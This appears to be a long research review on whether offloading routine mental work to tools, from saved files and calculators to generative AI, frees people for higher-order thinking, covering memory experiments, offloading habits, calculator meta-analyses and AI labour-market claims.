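# Does offloading routine cognition free people for higher-order thinking?

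## What the claim says and what must be true for it to hold

Cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as a written note, a calculator or an AI system, to reduce the mental work a task requires. People have long argued that handing routine mental work to a machine frees them for harder and more valuable thinking. Since the spread of generative AI, executives and officials have applied this argument to employment, claiming that workers whose tasks go to a machine will move up into jobs directing it, checking its output and deciding what it should do next.

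### The argument before AI

The best-known wording of the argument comes from the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that a good notation spares the brain needless work and "sets it free to concentrate on more advanced problems". His example was the division of whole numbers, which took the highest mathematical faculties before Arabic numerals but which compulsory schooling had since taught to nearly everyone in Western Europe. In his view, civilization advances as people add to the "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". His reason, included in the extract on Book Excerptise, a site of reading notes, was that operations of thought are like cavalry charges: an army has few of them, needs fresh horses for each, and should save them for decisive moments.

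In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept track of what he did in the hours he counted as work, to find out how much routine work could be saved. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think. He plotted graphs for hours and then saw at once what they meant. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the results into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He was his own only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. He also noticed that "clerical feasibility, not intellectual capability" had largely decided which problems he took on.

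That last observation gives the claim its strongest form. Offloading routine work saves people time, and it also makes it worthwhile to ask questions that used to take too much work to pursue. More questions mean more goals to set and more results to judge, which increases demand for people who can do both. In Licklider's division of labour, people would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, and computers would do the clerical work in between. He did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most things, and guessed that the partnership would last 15 years, or perhaps 10 or 500.

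Experience with earlier tools gives the argument some support. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) recall that Plato condemned writing as a form of offloading, and that few people now think literacy has weakened the human mind. They also cite the usual modern precedent, pooled classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' skills. But they suggest that generative AI might break the pattern because older tools took over storage and calculation, while a language model can take over composing a thought. They treat this as a hypothesis with early and limited support.

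Whitehead's remark supports the claim less than it first appears to, because he was writing about operations that people perform themselves. A pupil who has practised division until it needs no thought and a pupil who uses a calculator both save attention, but only the first can still do the sum without the device.

### From better thinking to better jobs

The current version of the claim appears in Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026). The company argues that people get "more room to direct the work, make the calls, and own the outcomes" as AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) take on more of the execution. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made a similar forecast in a memo to employees, writing that agents would let staff "focus less on rote work and more on thinking strategically" (Fortune, 17 June 2025). In the same memo, he said he expected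 AI to shrink Amazon's total corporate workforce within a few years.

Officials have made this argument about the labour market as a whole. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that AI replaces pieces of jobs more easily than entire jobs, and that agents work "under the guidance of human workers" (Quartz, *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a 'giant wave of unemployment'*). His colleague Jacob Helberg acknowledged that AI might displace some people but expected other opportunities to emerge, as they had with computers (Axios, *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers*, 2025).

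None of these statements quite amounts to a promise that the person who loses a job will be the one who supervises the machine. Microsoft describes people who still have their jobs, Jassy expects there to be fewer of them, and Helberg doesn't specify the new opportunities. The claim that displaced workers will move up comes from combining these statements, so it needs separate evidence.

Some researchers with no product to sell expect a slower version of the same shift. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of forecasts for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes a "patient" camp that includes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu. This camp expects AI to spread over decades while workers shift toward supervising it and toward tasks that complement it. The "alarmed" camp also expects employers to keep teams of people managing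 AI systems, but only in the short term. The two camps therefore disagree more about how much supervisory work there will be and how long it will last than about whether it will appear.

### What counts as routine

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the technical definition of offloading as using physical action to change what a task requires the mind to process, so that the task is less demanding. Its everyday examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The reminder is more relevant here because the claim about freed thinking concerns tools.

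Routine cognition is mental work that follows known steps, such as long division, recalling a fact or spelling a word. Higher-order thinking means framing problems, planning, judging and combining ideas. No single test captures it. Researchers have measured it with exam problems, essay scores and workers' own reports, so a finding about "critical thinking" means little unless the reader knows what the participants had to do.

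Whether a task is routine also depends on who is doing it. An accountant who divides 1,952 by 61 on paper follows a procedure and learns nothing, so using a calculator only saves effort. A ten-year-old has to estimate how many times 61 goes into 195, try 3, see that 12 is left over, bring down the 2 and find that 61 goes into 122 exactly twice. Estimating builds a sense of how large the answer ought to be, which later helps the child notice that a calculator's 320 is wrong when the answer is 32. A child who uses a calculator instead may miss the chance to develop that sense.

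People do not reliably limit offloading to routine tasks. According to *Get the unbalance right*, a 2026 paper on how offloading habits carry over between tasks, people tend to offload more than they need to. They also give AI more than routine work. Microsoft analysed more than 100,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant and classed 49 per cent as support for "cognitive work", which it defined as analysing information, solving problems, evaluating and thinking creatively. Support can mean helping people think or doing the thinking for them, and the classification does not separate the two. Even so, this pattern of use does not fit easily with the theory that the machine takes the routine work and leaves the rest to people.

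### Five conditions

For the whole claim to hold, five things have to be true.

1. The tool frees attention or time. Its saving, which may be attention, memory or hours, is the user's freed capacity. The saving can be small or nil if instructing and correcting the tool takes as long as the work did. Licklider listed the hours he spent teaching an assistant to plot graphs among his clerical burdens.

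2. What the tool frees goes into harder thinking. Call this reinvestment: the user spends the freed capacity on higher-order thinking about the same work, and not on more routine work, rest or unrelated thoughts. Grinschgl and Neubauer (2022), in *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, describe a common assumption among researchers that offloading releases mental resources which people can devote to other tasks. That they can is a finding about capacity. Whether they do depends on habits, incentives and, at work, on the employer.

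3. The harder thinking does not depend on the practice that the tool removes. If it does, the tool causes deskilling, in which people lose a skill or never acquire it because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. The accountant and the child face different risks here, since one has a skill to maintain and the other has yet to build it.

4. The person can still tell when the tool is wrong. Skulmowski (2023), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Digital Externalization*, describes an experiment in which participants stored information in a digital file and the experimenters sometimes altered it. Participants rarely noticed, and some replaced what they remembered with the false version. In later work, people who knew of earlier tampering were harder to mislead, so a warning helps. The condition matters most in a supervisory role, a job that consists of directing, checking and correcting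 the work of machines or other people.

5. Supervisory and strategic jobs exist in sufficient number, and displaced workers get them. A displaced worker is someone whose job or main tasks a machine has taken over. An economy could create plenty of supervisory jobs and fill them with other people, so the number of jobs and access to them need separate evidence.

The last condition is hard to meet. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. If each kiosk handles as many customers as a cashier did, the shop would need sixteen kiosks and four times as many customers to employ all four cashiers as overseers. In general, if one supervisor covers the work of *k* former workers, demand for that work must grow *k*-fold before supervision alone can employ them all.

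Demand sometimes does grow. Kupor (2026), director of the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, makes this argument in *This time is different*. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose. Kupor expects productivity gains from AI to pay for similar expansion and to create new kinds of job. The teller case is a counterexample to the idea that automation must shrink an occupation. It is little evidence about promotion, though, because a count of tellers does not show whether any particular teller moved up, moved sideways or left. Written testimony to the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions identifies the same gap in the public debate, where people argue over how many jobs AI will create or destroy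 but give far less attention to whether workers can get from one job to the next.

### Why studies of tool users cannot settle the matter

Most research on offloading compares people who have a tool with people who do not, or follows the same people before and after they get one. These studies can test conditions 1 to 4, which concern what happens to a person who uses the tool. They cannot test condition 5, because workers who lose their jobs to a machine drop out of any sample of people using it at work.

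Microsoft's survey illustrates the problem. Its research contractor questioned 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries, all of whom used AI and were either in full-time employment or self-employed. Sixty-six per cent said AI had let them spend more time on high-value work. This is self-reported evidence that many people who keep their roles feel the benefit the claim predicts. But the survey excluded anyone whose job had been cut the year before and who had not found another. Likewise, an interviewer who visited Tawil's shop after the kiosks arrived would meet only the remaining checkout workers, all of whom had become supervisors.

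Testing condition 5 requires different data, including records that follow individuals from the job they lost to whatever they did next, and counts of the supervisory jobs available. Margondai and colleagues find that laboratory experiments support a human role of specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems, but that field data from the labour market show little of this shift so far.

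### Three outcomes and two statistical terms

Even within conditions 1 to 4, studies that seem to conflict have often measured different outcomes. One is assisted performance, which is how well people do while they have the tool. Another is unaided performance, which is how well they do on the same kind of task after the tool is gone. A third is performance on a different task, for which they don't use the tool. Grinschgl and Neubauer report results of all three kinds from experiments on offloading. Participants who offloaded did the immediate task faster or with fewer errors, later remembered less of what they had offloaded, and did better on a second task they carried out alongside the first.

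These findings are compatible, and each bears on a different part of the claim. A gain in assisted performance shows that the tool works and may indicate that it saves time. Unaided performance bears on condition 3, and often on condition 4, since people who cannot do a task may struggle to check the result. A gain on a different task is evidence of freed capacity, but it is evidence of better higher-order thinking only if that task requires such thinking, which memorising another list of words does not.

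Because studies use different scales, researchers convert their results into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If pupils with a tool average 75 points, pupils without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil with the tool outscores about 69 per cent of pupils without it. At an effect size of 0.2 the figure is about 58 per cent, and at zero it is 50.

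A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into a weighted average, in which more precise studies, usually the larger ones, count for more. The average can mislead when it combines different kinds of results. Suppose a tool raises assisted performance by 0.5 and lowers unaided performance by 0.3. Weighting the two results equally would give an average gain of 0.1, which describes neither. Margondai and colleagues urge similar care with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Its I², a measure of inconsistency between studies, was 97.7 per cent, which means that chance accounts for almost none of the variation in results. Most of the experiments also predate today's language models.

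The choice of studies matters as much as the averaging. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, deliberately searched for harms and examined more than 500 empirical papers. They describe an "efficiency-atrophy paradox", in which digital tools improve short-term performance but may weaken unassisted thinking. They acknowledge that a search for harms cannot establish a net effect. The newest studies are also the shortest. All 22 recent AI papers in their separate search measured people on a single occasion, and only two had any component that lasted for weeks. Studies of that length would not detect the loss of a skill that fades over years of disuse.

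## Does handing over a memory task free the mind for another one?

It is hard to tell in an office whether a tool frees attention, because workers who get new software often get new duties and deadlines too. Psychologists isolate the question in the laboratory by giving people something to remember, letting them store it outside their heads only some of the time, and measuring how well they do the next task. The capacity that might be freed is mainly working memory, the small store that holds information while a person is using it.

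### Saving one list to learn another

Storm and Stone (2015) introduced the experiment that most later work copies in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*. Stone and Storm's *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, a second account of the experiment, describes the procedure. Each of 20 students opened a PDF file containing ten common nouns and studied it for 20 seconds. On half the trials, the experimenter then told the student to save the file to a personal folder, which guaranteed a second look before the test on that list. On the other half, the student closed the file and got no second look. The student then studied a second list of ten nouns for 20 seconds, counted backwards in threes for 20 seconds, recited as many words as possible from the second list, and finally took the test on the first list.

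The students treated the second list the same way on both kinds of trial, so any difference in how well they recalled it has to come from whether they had saved the first. They recalled 43 per cent of the second list after saving and 33 per cent after not saving, a gain of 10 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few students, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 17 points.

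In the next experiment, the researchers told 48 students that saving did not always work. For half, it worked every time. The other half had a locked folder and got an error message whenever they tried to reopen a file. Students with the working folder recalled 39 per cent of the second list after saving and 30 per cent after not saving. Those with the locked folder recalled 35 per cent either way. Stone and Storm argue that people stop trying to remember the first list only if they trust they can get it back. In their view, a student who has seen the error message keeps trying to remember the first list while studying the second, so saving doesn't help.

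A third experiment, with 40 students, varied the length of the first list. When it had eight words, saving it raised recall of the second list from 30 to 44 per cent. When it had two words, recall was 48 per cent with saving and 49 per cent without, because two words take so little effort to remember that saving them doesn't help. Without saving, having to remember eight words instead of two lowered recall of the second list by about 19 points. Saving recovered 14 of those points, or roughly three-quarters. This estimate is approximate because it compares different groups of 20 students.

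Outside the laboratory, people rarely save everything. In *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, Fellers and Storm (2024) had participants save some of the items in a list, either by clicking a button or by writing them by hand. Both methods improved memory for the unsaved items. The effect is similar for things people intend to do later. The review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes an experiment by Dupont and colleagues in which participants set reminders for their most valuable tasks and then remembered more of the less valuable ones they had kept in their heads.

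### From word lists to arithmetic

Learning a second list of nouns takes much the same kind of thinking as learning the first. Runge, Frings and Tempel (2019), in *Saving-enhanced performance*, therefore tested whether saving a list would help people with a demanding, unrelated task. They used modular arithmetic, which relies heavily on working memory. In a typical problem, participants judge whether 7 ≡ 4 (mod 3) is true, which they can do by subtracting 4 from 7 and checking whether the result divides evenly by 3. Participants solved more of these problems when they had been able to save the word list they had just studied.

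The gain was modest. *A functional near-infrared spectroscopy study on the prefrontal correlates of cognitive offloading* (Geissler, Gauselmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that in earlier experiments by the same research group, participants solved about 68 per cent of the problems after saving and 64 per cent after not saving. Geissler and colleagues then tried a more office-like version. Twenty-six people looked up facts online while an AI-based program collected the facts they found in a sidebar. The program either kept or deleted the contents, and the participants did arithmetic before returning to the facts.

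Over the whole set of problems, saving made no difference to speed or accuracy. But on the first five problems after the first round of research, people took 4.5 seconds per problem after saving and 5.2 after deletion. If that result is right, the benefit lasted less than half a minute. The researchers had not planned this comparison as their main test, so it needs repeating. They also measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain and found less activity after saving in a region that helps hold information in mind, which fits the idea of a lighter load.

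### Attempts to repeat the finding

Several teams have reproduced the basic memory effect. *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world* (Flusberg and Ramos, 2018) used paper instead of a computer. Fifty students either filed the first list in a folder or shredded it, and they recalled an average of 3.89 words from the second list after filing and 3.29 after shredding. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (Runge, Frings and Tempel, 2020) replicated the effect with words and extended it to sequences of finger movements.

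The clearest failure to find the effect comes from some of the same researchers. *Electrophysiological correlates of saving-enhanced memory* (Runge, Frings and colleagues, 2021) is a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before anyone collected data. The 52 students recalled on average 4.93 words after saving and 4.72 after not saving, a difference small enough to be chance. The team suggest that the slower presentation may have mattered, since students saw the words one by one over 40 seconds. They also suggest that journals may have exaggerated the effect by favouring positive results, noting that 44 per cent of registered reports in psychology have positive results, against 96 per cent of ordinary papers.

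The effect sizes support that suspicion. Each participant in these studies did both kinds of trial, so the effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of individual gains. It was between 0.72 and 0.93 in Storm and Stone's experiments, which had 20 to 24 people in each key condition. It fell to 0.47 with paper lists, 0.36 in the 2019 study and 0.16 in the registered report. Effect sizes often decline like this when small early studies happen to overestimate a real effect. The registered report does not refute the effect, because a study of its size would miss a true effect of 0.36 about one time in five. Saving probably does help, but by less than the first experiments suggested.

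A larger set of experiments found almost no benefit from taking screenshots. In *Digital amnesia*, Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026) ran seven preregistered experiments with 892 students, comparing those who took screenshots of pictures with those who only looked at them. Taking screenshots consistently weakened memory for the captured pictures. The screenshot group did no better at modular arithmetic and, if anything, tended to be slower. They were also no better at recognising pictures they saw afterwards. Their one gain was in recalling a second set of drawings, where they remembered 18.7 per cent against 15.6 per cent for the other group, but this appeared only when the researchers gave credit for drawings that students had assigned to the wrong set.

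Fabrizio and colleagues did not design these experiments as replications, and one difference may explain much of the gap. In all the experiments that looked for a benefit, participants did not know that a memory test was coming. A screenshot can't spare people the effort of remembering a picture if they weren't trying to remember it. If this explains the gap, saving something frees the mind only when a person would otherwise have worked to remember it.

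### Why saving might help

Psychologists have three main explanations for the benefit. One is that saving the first list frees working memory. A person who trusts the saved file stops rehearsing that list and has more room to take in the second. The arithmetic result supports this explanation, because people are unlikely to mistake a noun from the first list for the answer to a sum.

Another possible explanation is reduced interference. Words from the first list come to mind when people try to recall the second, and saving that list may let people push them aside. This would resemble directed forgetting, in which people told to forget one list remember the next one better. As evidence for interference, Fellers and Storm found that participants who began recall with the unsaved items showed a larger benefit than those who began with the saved ones. If the whole benefit arose during study,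 the order of recall should not matter. But participants in the free-recall test chose the order themselves, so those who started with unsaved items may have differed in other ways.

The remaining explanation is that saving creates a mental break. According to the British Psychological Society, Storm and Stone suggest that this "event boundary" keeps the two lists from running together in memory. The act of saving cannot be enough, because students with the locked folder performed the same steps and gained nothing. Shredding a list must also be at least as clear a break as filing it. Trusting the saved copy may still let people turn their attention to something else, but that is difficult to distinguish from freeing working memory.

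Runge, Frings and Tempel concluded from their 2020 experiments that at least two processes contribute to the memory benefit: people learn the new material better, and they face less interference when recalling it. The 2021 registered report was an attempt to separate the two processes by recording brain waves, but it found no reliable memory benefit, so the recordings could not distinguish between them.

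How strongly the finding supports the claim about freed thinking depends on which explanation is right. Released working memory could help with any demanding task that follows, whereas reduced interference helps mainly when the next task resembles the last, as one list of nouns resembles another. Storm suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* that putting old information out of mind could also help people think of new ideas and solve difficult problems. The saving experiments did not test this. Their second tasks were memorising words and doing sums, both of which are routine cognition, and the tests came within minutes.

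The benefit may also be smaller for people with less working memory. According to a summary of Buchli and Storm's work (2025), people with more working memory gained more from saving across three experiments.

### Faster now, forgotten later

In all the saving experiments, the researcher told participants what to do next. A pilot using autopilot or an office worker with a spare hour has to decide how to use the capacity a tool frees. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) came closer to that situation in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, and also measured the drawbacks of offloading.

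Participants copied patterns of everyday objects on a tablet that could not show the model and the copy together. They could memorise several objects at a time or keep going back to look at the model. Going back is the offloading strategy, because it relies more on the screen and less on memory. In the first experiment, 172 students copied 20 patterns of 12 objects. Half could reopen the model immediately, and the other half had to wait two seconds each time.

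Students who did not have to wait looked at the model 3.6 times per pattern, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They also finished faster, in 49 seconds compared with 55, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time. Accuracy was nearly perfect in both groups. The drawback appeared only in a surprise test, when students had to rebuild the patterns from memory. Those who had offloaded more put 5.9 of 12 objects in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those who had offloaded less.

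In the third experiment, with another 172 students, the researchers tested whether people could use the freed capacity to learn the patterns after all. They forced half the students to offload as much as possible by letting them copy only one object per look. They also told half of each group that a memory test would follow.

| How students copied | Told of the test? | Seconds per pattern | Objects later put in the right place, of 12 |
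|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | No | 42.6 | 4.7 |
| Free choice | Yes | 45.4 | 5.2 |
| One object per look | No | 35.4 | 1.8 |
| One object per look | Yes | 45.4 | 4.2 |

Students who had to copy one object at a time and did not expect a test worked quickly and remembered very little. Those who copied in the same way but expected a test remembered more than twice as much, nearly matching the students who had a free choice. Offloading had evidently left them capacity to learn, but they used it only when they expected a test. Learning also took time. Students who knew about the test were slower on average, and in the one-object group the extra ten seconds per pattern eliminated the speed advantage.

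This is the best laboratory evidence on reinvesting freed capacity, and it suggests that goals matter, because people given spare capacity learned only when they were told what to learn. However, the experimenter set the goal, and learning where objects belong is still quite different from judging or planning.

The memory loss, like the benefit, also seems to depend on trusting that the information was saved. The title of a 2021 paper by Schooler and Storm, included in UC Santa Cruz's list of Benjamin Storm's publications, states that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they perceive saving as reliable. Psychologists call a related pattern with computers and online facts the "Google effect". The loss hardly matters for a shopping list, but it matters more when a person will later need the stored material to judge a tool's output.

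### When people choose to offload

A sensible user would accept that drawback only when the help is worth it, and to some extent people do this. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), participants could choose which word pairs to save on a computer, and they saved the hardest ones. But research on offloading habits has also found that people tend to take more help than they need.

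Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, measured the excess with a game. Players drag numbered circles off the screen in order, and some circles briefly show a colour that tells the player which side to drag them to when their turn comes. A player can remember the instruction and earn 10 points for each correct circle. Or the player can immediately move the circle next to the correct side, as a reminder, and earn between 2 and 9 points. The value at which the two strategies pay equally well is

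break-even value = 10 × (accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders).

Untrained players got 65 per cent right from memory and 97 per cent with reminders, so reminders break even at about 6.7 points per circle. At 6 points, for example, reminders earn an average of 5.8 points per circle and memory earns 6.5, so a player should rely on memory. But these players switched to reminders at about 5.1 points.

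Part of the reason is that they underrated their own memory. Before the main task, they predicted getting 47 per cent right without reminders. Ngai and Gilbert had another group predict their score before each of five practice rounds and then see their actual score. That group's predictions were more accurate, and their excess use of reminders fell by about half, from 1.6 points to 0.8. In a second experiment, with 416 people, making predictions without feedback did not help.

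Low confidence doesn't fully explain why people set too many reminders. *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle* (2025), a brain-imaging study that used a similar task, found that participants predicted their own accuracy well. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert (2020) gave similar training that improved people's predictions, but those people still set too many reminders. The researchers suggest that some may want to avoid mental effort, while others may prefer a steady score or fear looking stupid.

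Of these motives, avoiding effort is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that offloading frees people for higher-order thinking, because someone who sets a reminder to avoid effort has little reason to put the saved effort into something harder. Incentives can weaken this motive. Ngai and Gilbert cite earlier work in which paying people for good decisions reduced their preference for the easier option. In their own study, they paid a bonus to the higher-scoring half of the players, which Engeler and Gilbert had not done.

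## Calculators and mathematical thinking

The experiments on saving lists lasted minutes, and the researchers chose what people did with any spare attention. Calculators have been tried for much longer, and teachers have argued about them since the 1970s. Supporters made the same claim for them that executives now make for AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* (1987), a supporter said of pupils that using a calculator "frees them to think about how you go about solving the problem". More than 100 studies have compared pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who did not, and many of them tested problem solving as well as arithmetic. Solving problems in a mathematics test is closer to higher-order thinking than learning a list of nouns is, though it still differs from planning or judging at work.

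### What a calculator leaves to the pupil

*The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) splits a calculation into three stages: framing the problem, computing, and interpreting the result. A calculator does only the second. When friends split a restaurant bill, it can add and divide, but one of them has to decide which numbers to add and know to divide the total. A language model can do all three stages, so findings about calculators may not apply to it.

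The steps a calculator leaves to the pupil can be harder than the calculation itself. Ruthven (2009), in *Towards a calculator-aware number curriculum*, describes how pupils near the end of English primary school tried to work out how many 42-seat coaches 313 people would need for a trip, and how many places would be spare. The answer is eight coaches, with 23 spare places. About 60 per cent of the pupils used a calculator at some point, most often to divide 313 by 42, which gives 7.452380952. Karen assumed she had pressed a wrong key, repeated the sum, and then tried 42 divided by 313. Damon answered seven coaches with four spare places, because the display began with 7.4. Other pupils multiplied 42 by 7, got 294, and saw that this was 19 short of 313. They decided on seven coaches with 19 spare places, when in fact 19 people would have had no seat.

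Joanne found the right answer by trial and error. She multiplied 42 by 12, saw that the result was too high, tried 10, then tried 8 and worked out the spare places. She used the calculator for every multiplication, even 42 × 10, although she had earlier multiplied 24 by 10 in her head within a second. Ruthven thinks that leaving the calculations to the calculator freed her attention to keep track of her strategy and make sense of the results. If so, this is a small case of reinvestment. But the calculator did the same work for Karen and Damon, and it did not help them because they did not know what the digits after the decimal point meant.

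Nursing students face a similar division of labour when they calculate drug doses. The review *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* describes three studies of calculators in dosage exams. Shockley and colleagues found that students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. Grugnetti and colleagues randomly assigned students to work with or without a calculator. Those with calculators scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance, and the calculators did not help with conceptual problems. The third study found no significant differences. None of the three found that using a calculator for the arithmetic improved students' understanding of the problem.

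### What the pooled studies found

In a typical classroom study, two groups of pupils follow the same mathematics curriculum, one with calculators and one without, and then take a test. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 such studies in 1986, and Aimee Ellington pooled 54 newer ones in 2003. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), an evidence review for an English education charity, tabulates the main effect sizes. A positive number means that the pupils who had calculators in lessons scored higher.

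| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, no calculator in the test | 0.14 (57 studies) | −0.02 (14 studies) |
| Calculation skills, calculator in the test | 0.64 (29 studies) | 0.32 (19 studies) |
| Problem solving | 0.20 (33 studies) | 0.22 (12 studies) |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 (56 studies) | 0.20 (12 studies) |

Hodgen and colleagues give more weight to Ellington's results, because calculators and pupils' familiarity with them had changed a good deal since the earlier studies. Her figure of 0.32 is for "operational skills", which covers both computation and the understanding of concepts. She also reported the two separately. With a calculator in the test, the effect was 0.41 for computation and 0.44 for concepts. Without one, it was −0.02 and −0.05. Pupils who had learned with calculators therefore did clearly better than other pupils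 when tested with them, and about the same when tested without them. The effect on operational skills as a whole was 0.17 without calculators, so "no harm" is a safer summary than either a loss or a gain.

The problem-solving result bears most directly on the claim that offloading frees people for better thinking. The benefit was modest, with an effect size of 0.22, meaning that the average pupil in the calculator group outscored about 59 per cent of the other group.

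The reason for the improvement in problem solving is less clear. Pupils who have calculators in the test may score higher simply because they make fewer arithmetic errors. Hodgen and colleagues' table does not separate tests taken with and without calculators for Ellington's problem-solving figure. But her earlier dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), which pooled 53 studies, found that problem solving improved in all grades even when pupils took the test without calculators. That supports the claim, since the improvement must then have come from the lessons. Pupils may have had time to work through more problems, or may have tried harder because they liked the subject more.

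Ellington also found a good deal of unexplained variation between the studies she averaged. Effects on problem solving were larger in the 22 of her 54 studies that were about graphic calculators, which draw the curve of an equation as well as doing sums. These calculators relieve pupils of arithmetic, but they also give them a new way to see the mathematics, by showing how a curve moves as its equation changes. Ellington suggested that problem solving may benefit most when teachers use materials written for use with calculators.

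Children's arithmetic scores can differ widely depending on whether they have calculators. *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004), a draft conference paper, examines results on ten whole-number arithmetic problems from a national test of American nine-year-olds. The organisers gave a random subsample calculators and gave the others only pencil and paper. In 1999, children with calculators averaged 85.3 per cent on these problems, and children without them averaged 57.2 per cent. In multiplication, the scores were 87.9 and 42.5 per cent. Between 1990 and 1999, scores rose by 2.4 points with calculators but fell by 1.9 points without them.

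Loveless concluded that critics were right to fear calculators could become a crutch. His figures show that many nine-year-olds could get an answer only with a calculator, but not that calculators caused this dependence. American schools also changed their textbooks and put less emphasis on computation in the 1990s, and he listed both changes as possible causes of the decline.

For the question of deskilling, the biggest gap in this research is the lack of long-term follow-up. Most of the studies in Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis tested pupils immediately after the teaching. Hodgen and colleagues judge that too few retested pupils later, or tested whether they could use what they had learned in other subjects, to support any conclusion. Ellington's earlier dissertation also found too few data on retention to give a statistically significant result, and too few on transfer to attempt an analysis.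 So when Voinea and colleagues report that four meta-analyses of calculators and other computer use found no general erosion of skill, this mostly means no erosion by the end of the course. The studies provide little evidence about adults who have not divided on paper for twenty years.

### Younger and older pupils

Hembree and Dessart did find worse results in one group, pupils in Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten. The effect on calculation without a calculator was −0.152, which put the average child in the calculator group at about the 44th percentile of the other group. This result was statistically significant, but it came from only seven studies, and newer research has done little to check it. Loveless points out that fewer than a fifth of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis included pupils in Grade 4 or below, the years in which children learn basic arithmetic. Ellington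 advised teachers of those grades to use calculators only for experiments and for developing concepts.

In international tests, the link between calculator policy and scores also differs by age. Hodgen analysed results from the 2007 round of TIMSS, which compares mathematics and science attainment across countries. Year 5 pupils, aged nine or ten, scored lower in countries that allowed free use of calculators than in countries that restricted or banned them. But Year 9 pupils, aged thirteen or fourteen, scored higher in countries that allowed free use than in countries that banned calculators.

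Both patterns fit the contrast between the ten-year-old learning to divide and the accountant who already can. By fourteen, most pupils have already practised arithmetic, and a calculator saves them time on algebra or statistics.

TIMSS cannot establish this, though. Countries that ban calculators in primary school may also spend more hours on arithmetic or train their teachers differently, and a government may change its calculator policy because of poor results. The reversal is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that permissive countries have weaker schools. But a country can set different rules for young children and teenagers, so the two comparisons may not involve the same groups of countries.

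Within England, the Leverhulme Numeracy Research Programme found lower attainment both among primary pupils who rarely had access to calculators and among those who had access on most days. This finding is also correlational. Hodgen and colleagues conclude from the evidence as a whole that primary pupils should not use calculators every day and that secondary pupils should have freer access. The English government was stricter in its 2013 curriculum, which Boorman quotes in *Should primary school children be 'calculator aware' or 'calculator beware'?*. It told schools to introduce calculators only near the end of primary school, and only to pupils whose written and mental arithmetic was already secure.

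### When teachers plan for the calculator

The Calculator-Aware Number project took almost the opposite approach. Its team worked with teachers in four clusters of primary schools in England and Wales before the first national curriculum came into force. Children always had a calculator available and chose when to use it. Teachers stopped teaching the standard written methods, such as column multiplication, but strongly emphasized mental arithmetic and had children explain their methods to one another. The calculator was therefore for sums the children could not do in their heads.

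Ruthven gives an example of how this could work. Suppose a child adds 10 to a number by counting on in ones, which is slow and easy to get wrong. The teacher has the child add 10 to several numbers on the calculator and look at how the digits change. Next the child predicts the answer before pressing the equals key, and finally tries to beat a classmate who is using the calculator. The calculator replaces the counting only until the child finds a quicker method. Another child had to work out what to subtract from 67 to leave 18. The child guessed 40, saw that the calculator gave 27, and tried a bigger number. Each guess took only a moment to check, and a wrong one helped the child choose the next.

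One critic, Helvia Bierhoff, objected that some calculator exercises contributed hardly more than if a teacher had dictated the answers. In these exercises, children continued a pattern such as 91, 81, 71, 61. Ruthven replied that it depends on what the child has to do. To set the calculator to produce the pattern, a child must first realise that each step subtracts 10, whereas a child continuing it by eye can simply copy the shape of the digits.

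Ruthven and his colleagues later studied pupils who entered these schools after the project's special support had ended, and compared them with pupils in similar schools that had not taken part. In interviews, pupils from both groups worked on a set of number problems using whatever methods they chose. In the former project schools, 38 per cent did every problem in their heads, compared with 19 per cent in the other schools. When asked for the cost of five 19p stamps, 16 of 29 pupils from the project schools used an efficient mental method, such as taking 5p from five lots of 20p, compared with 6 of 27 from the other schools.

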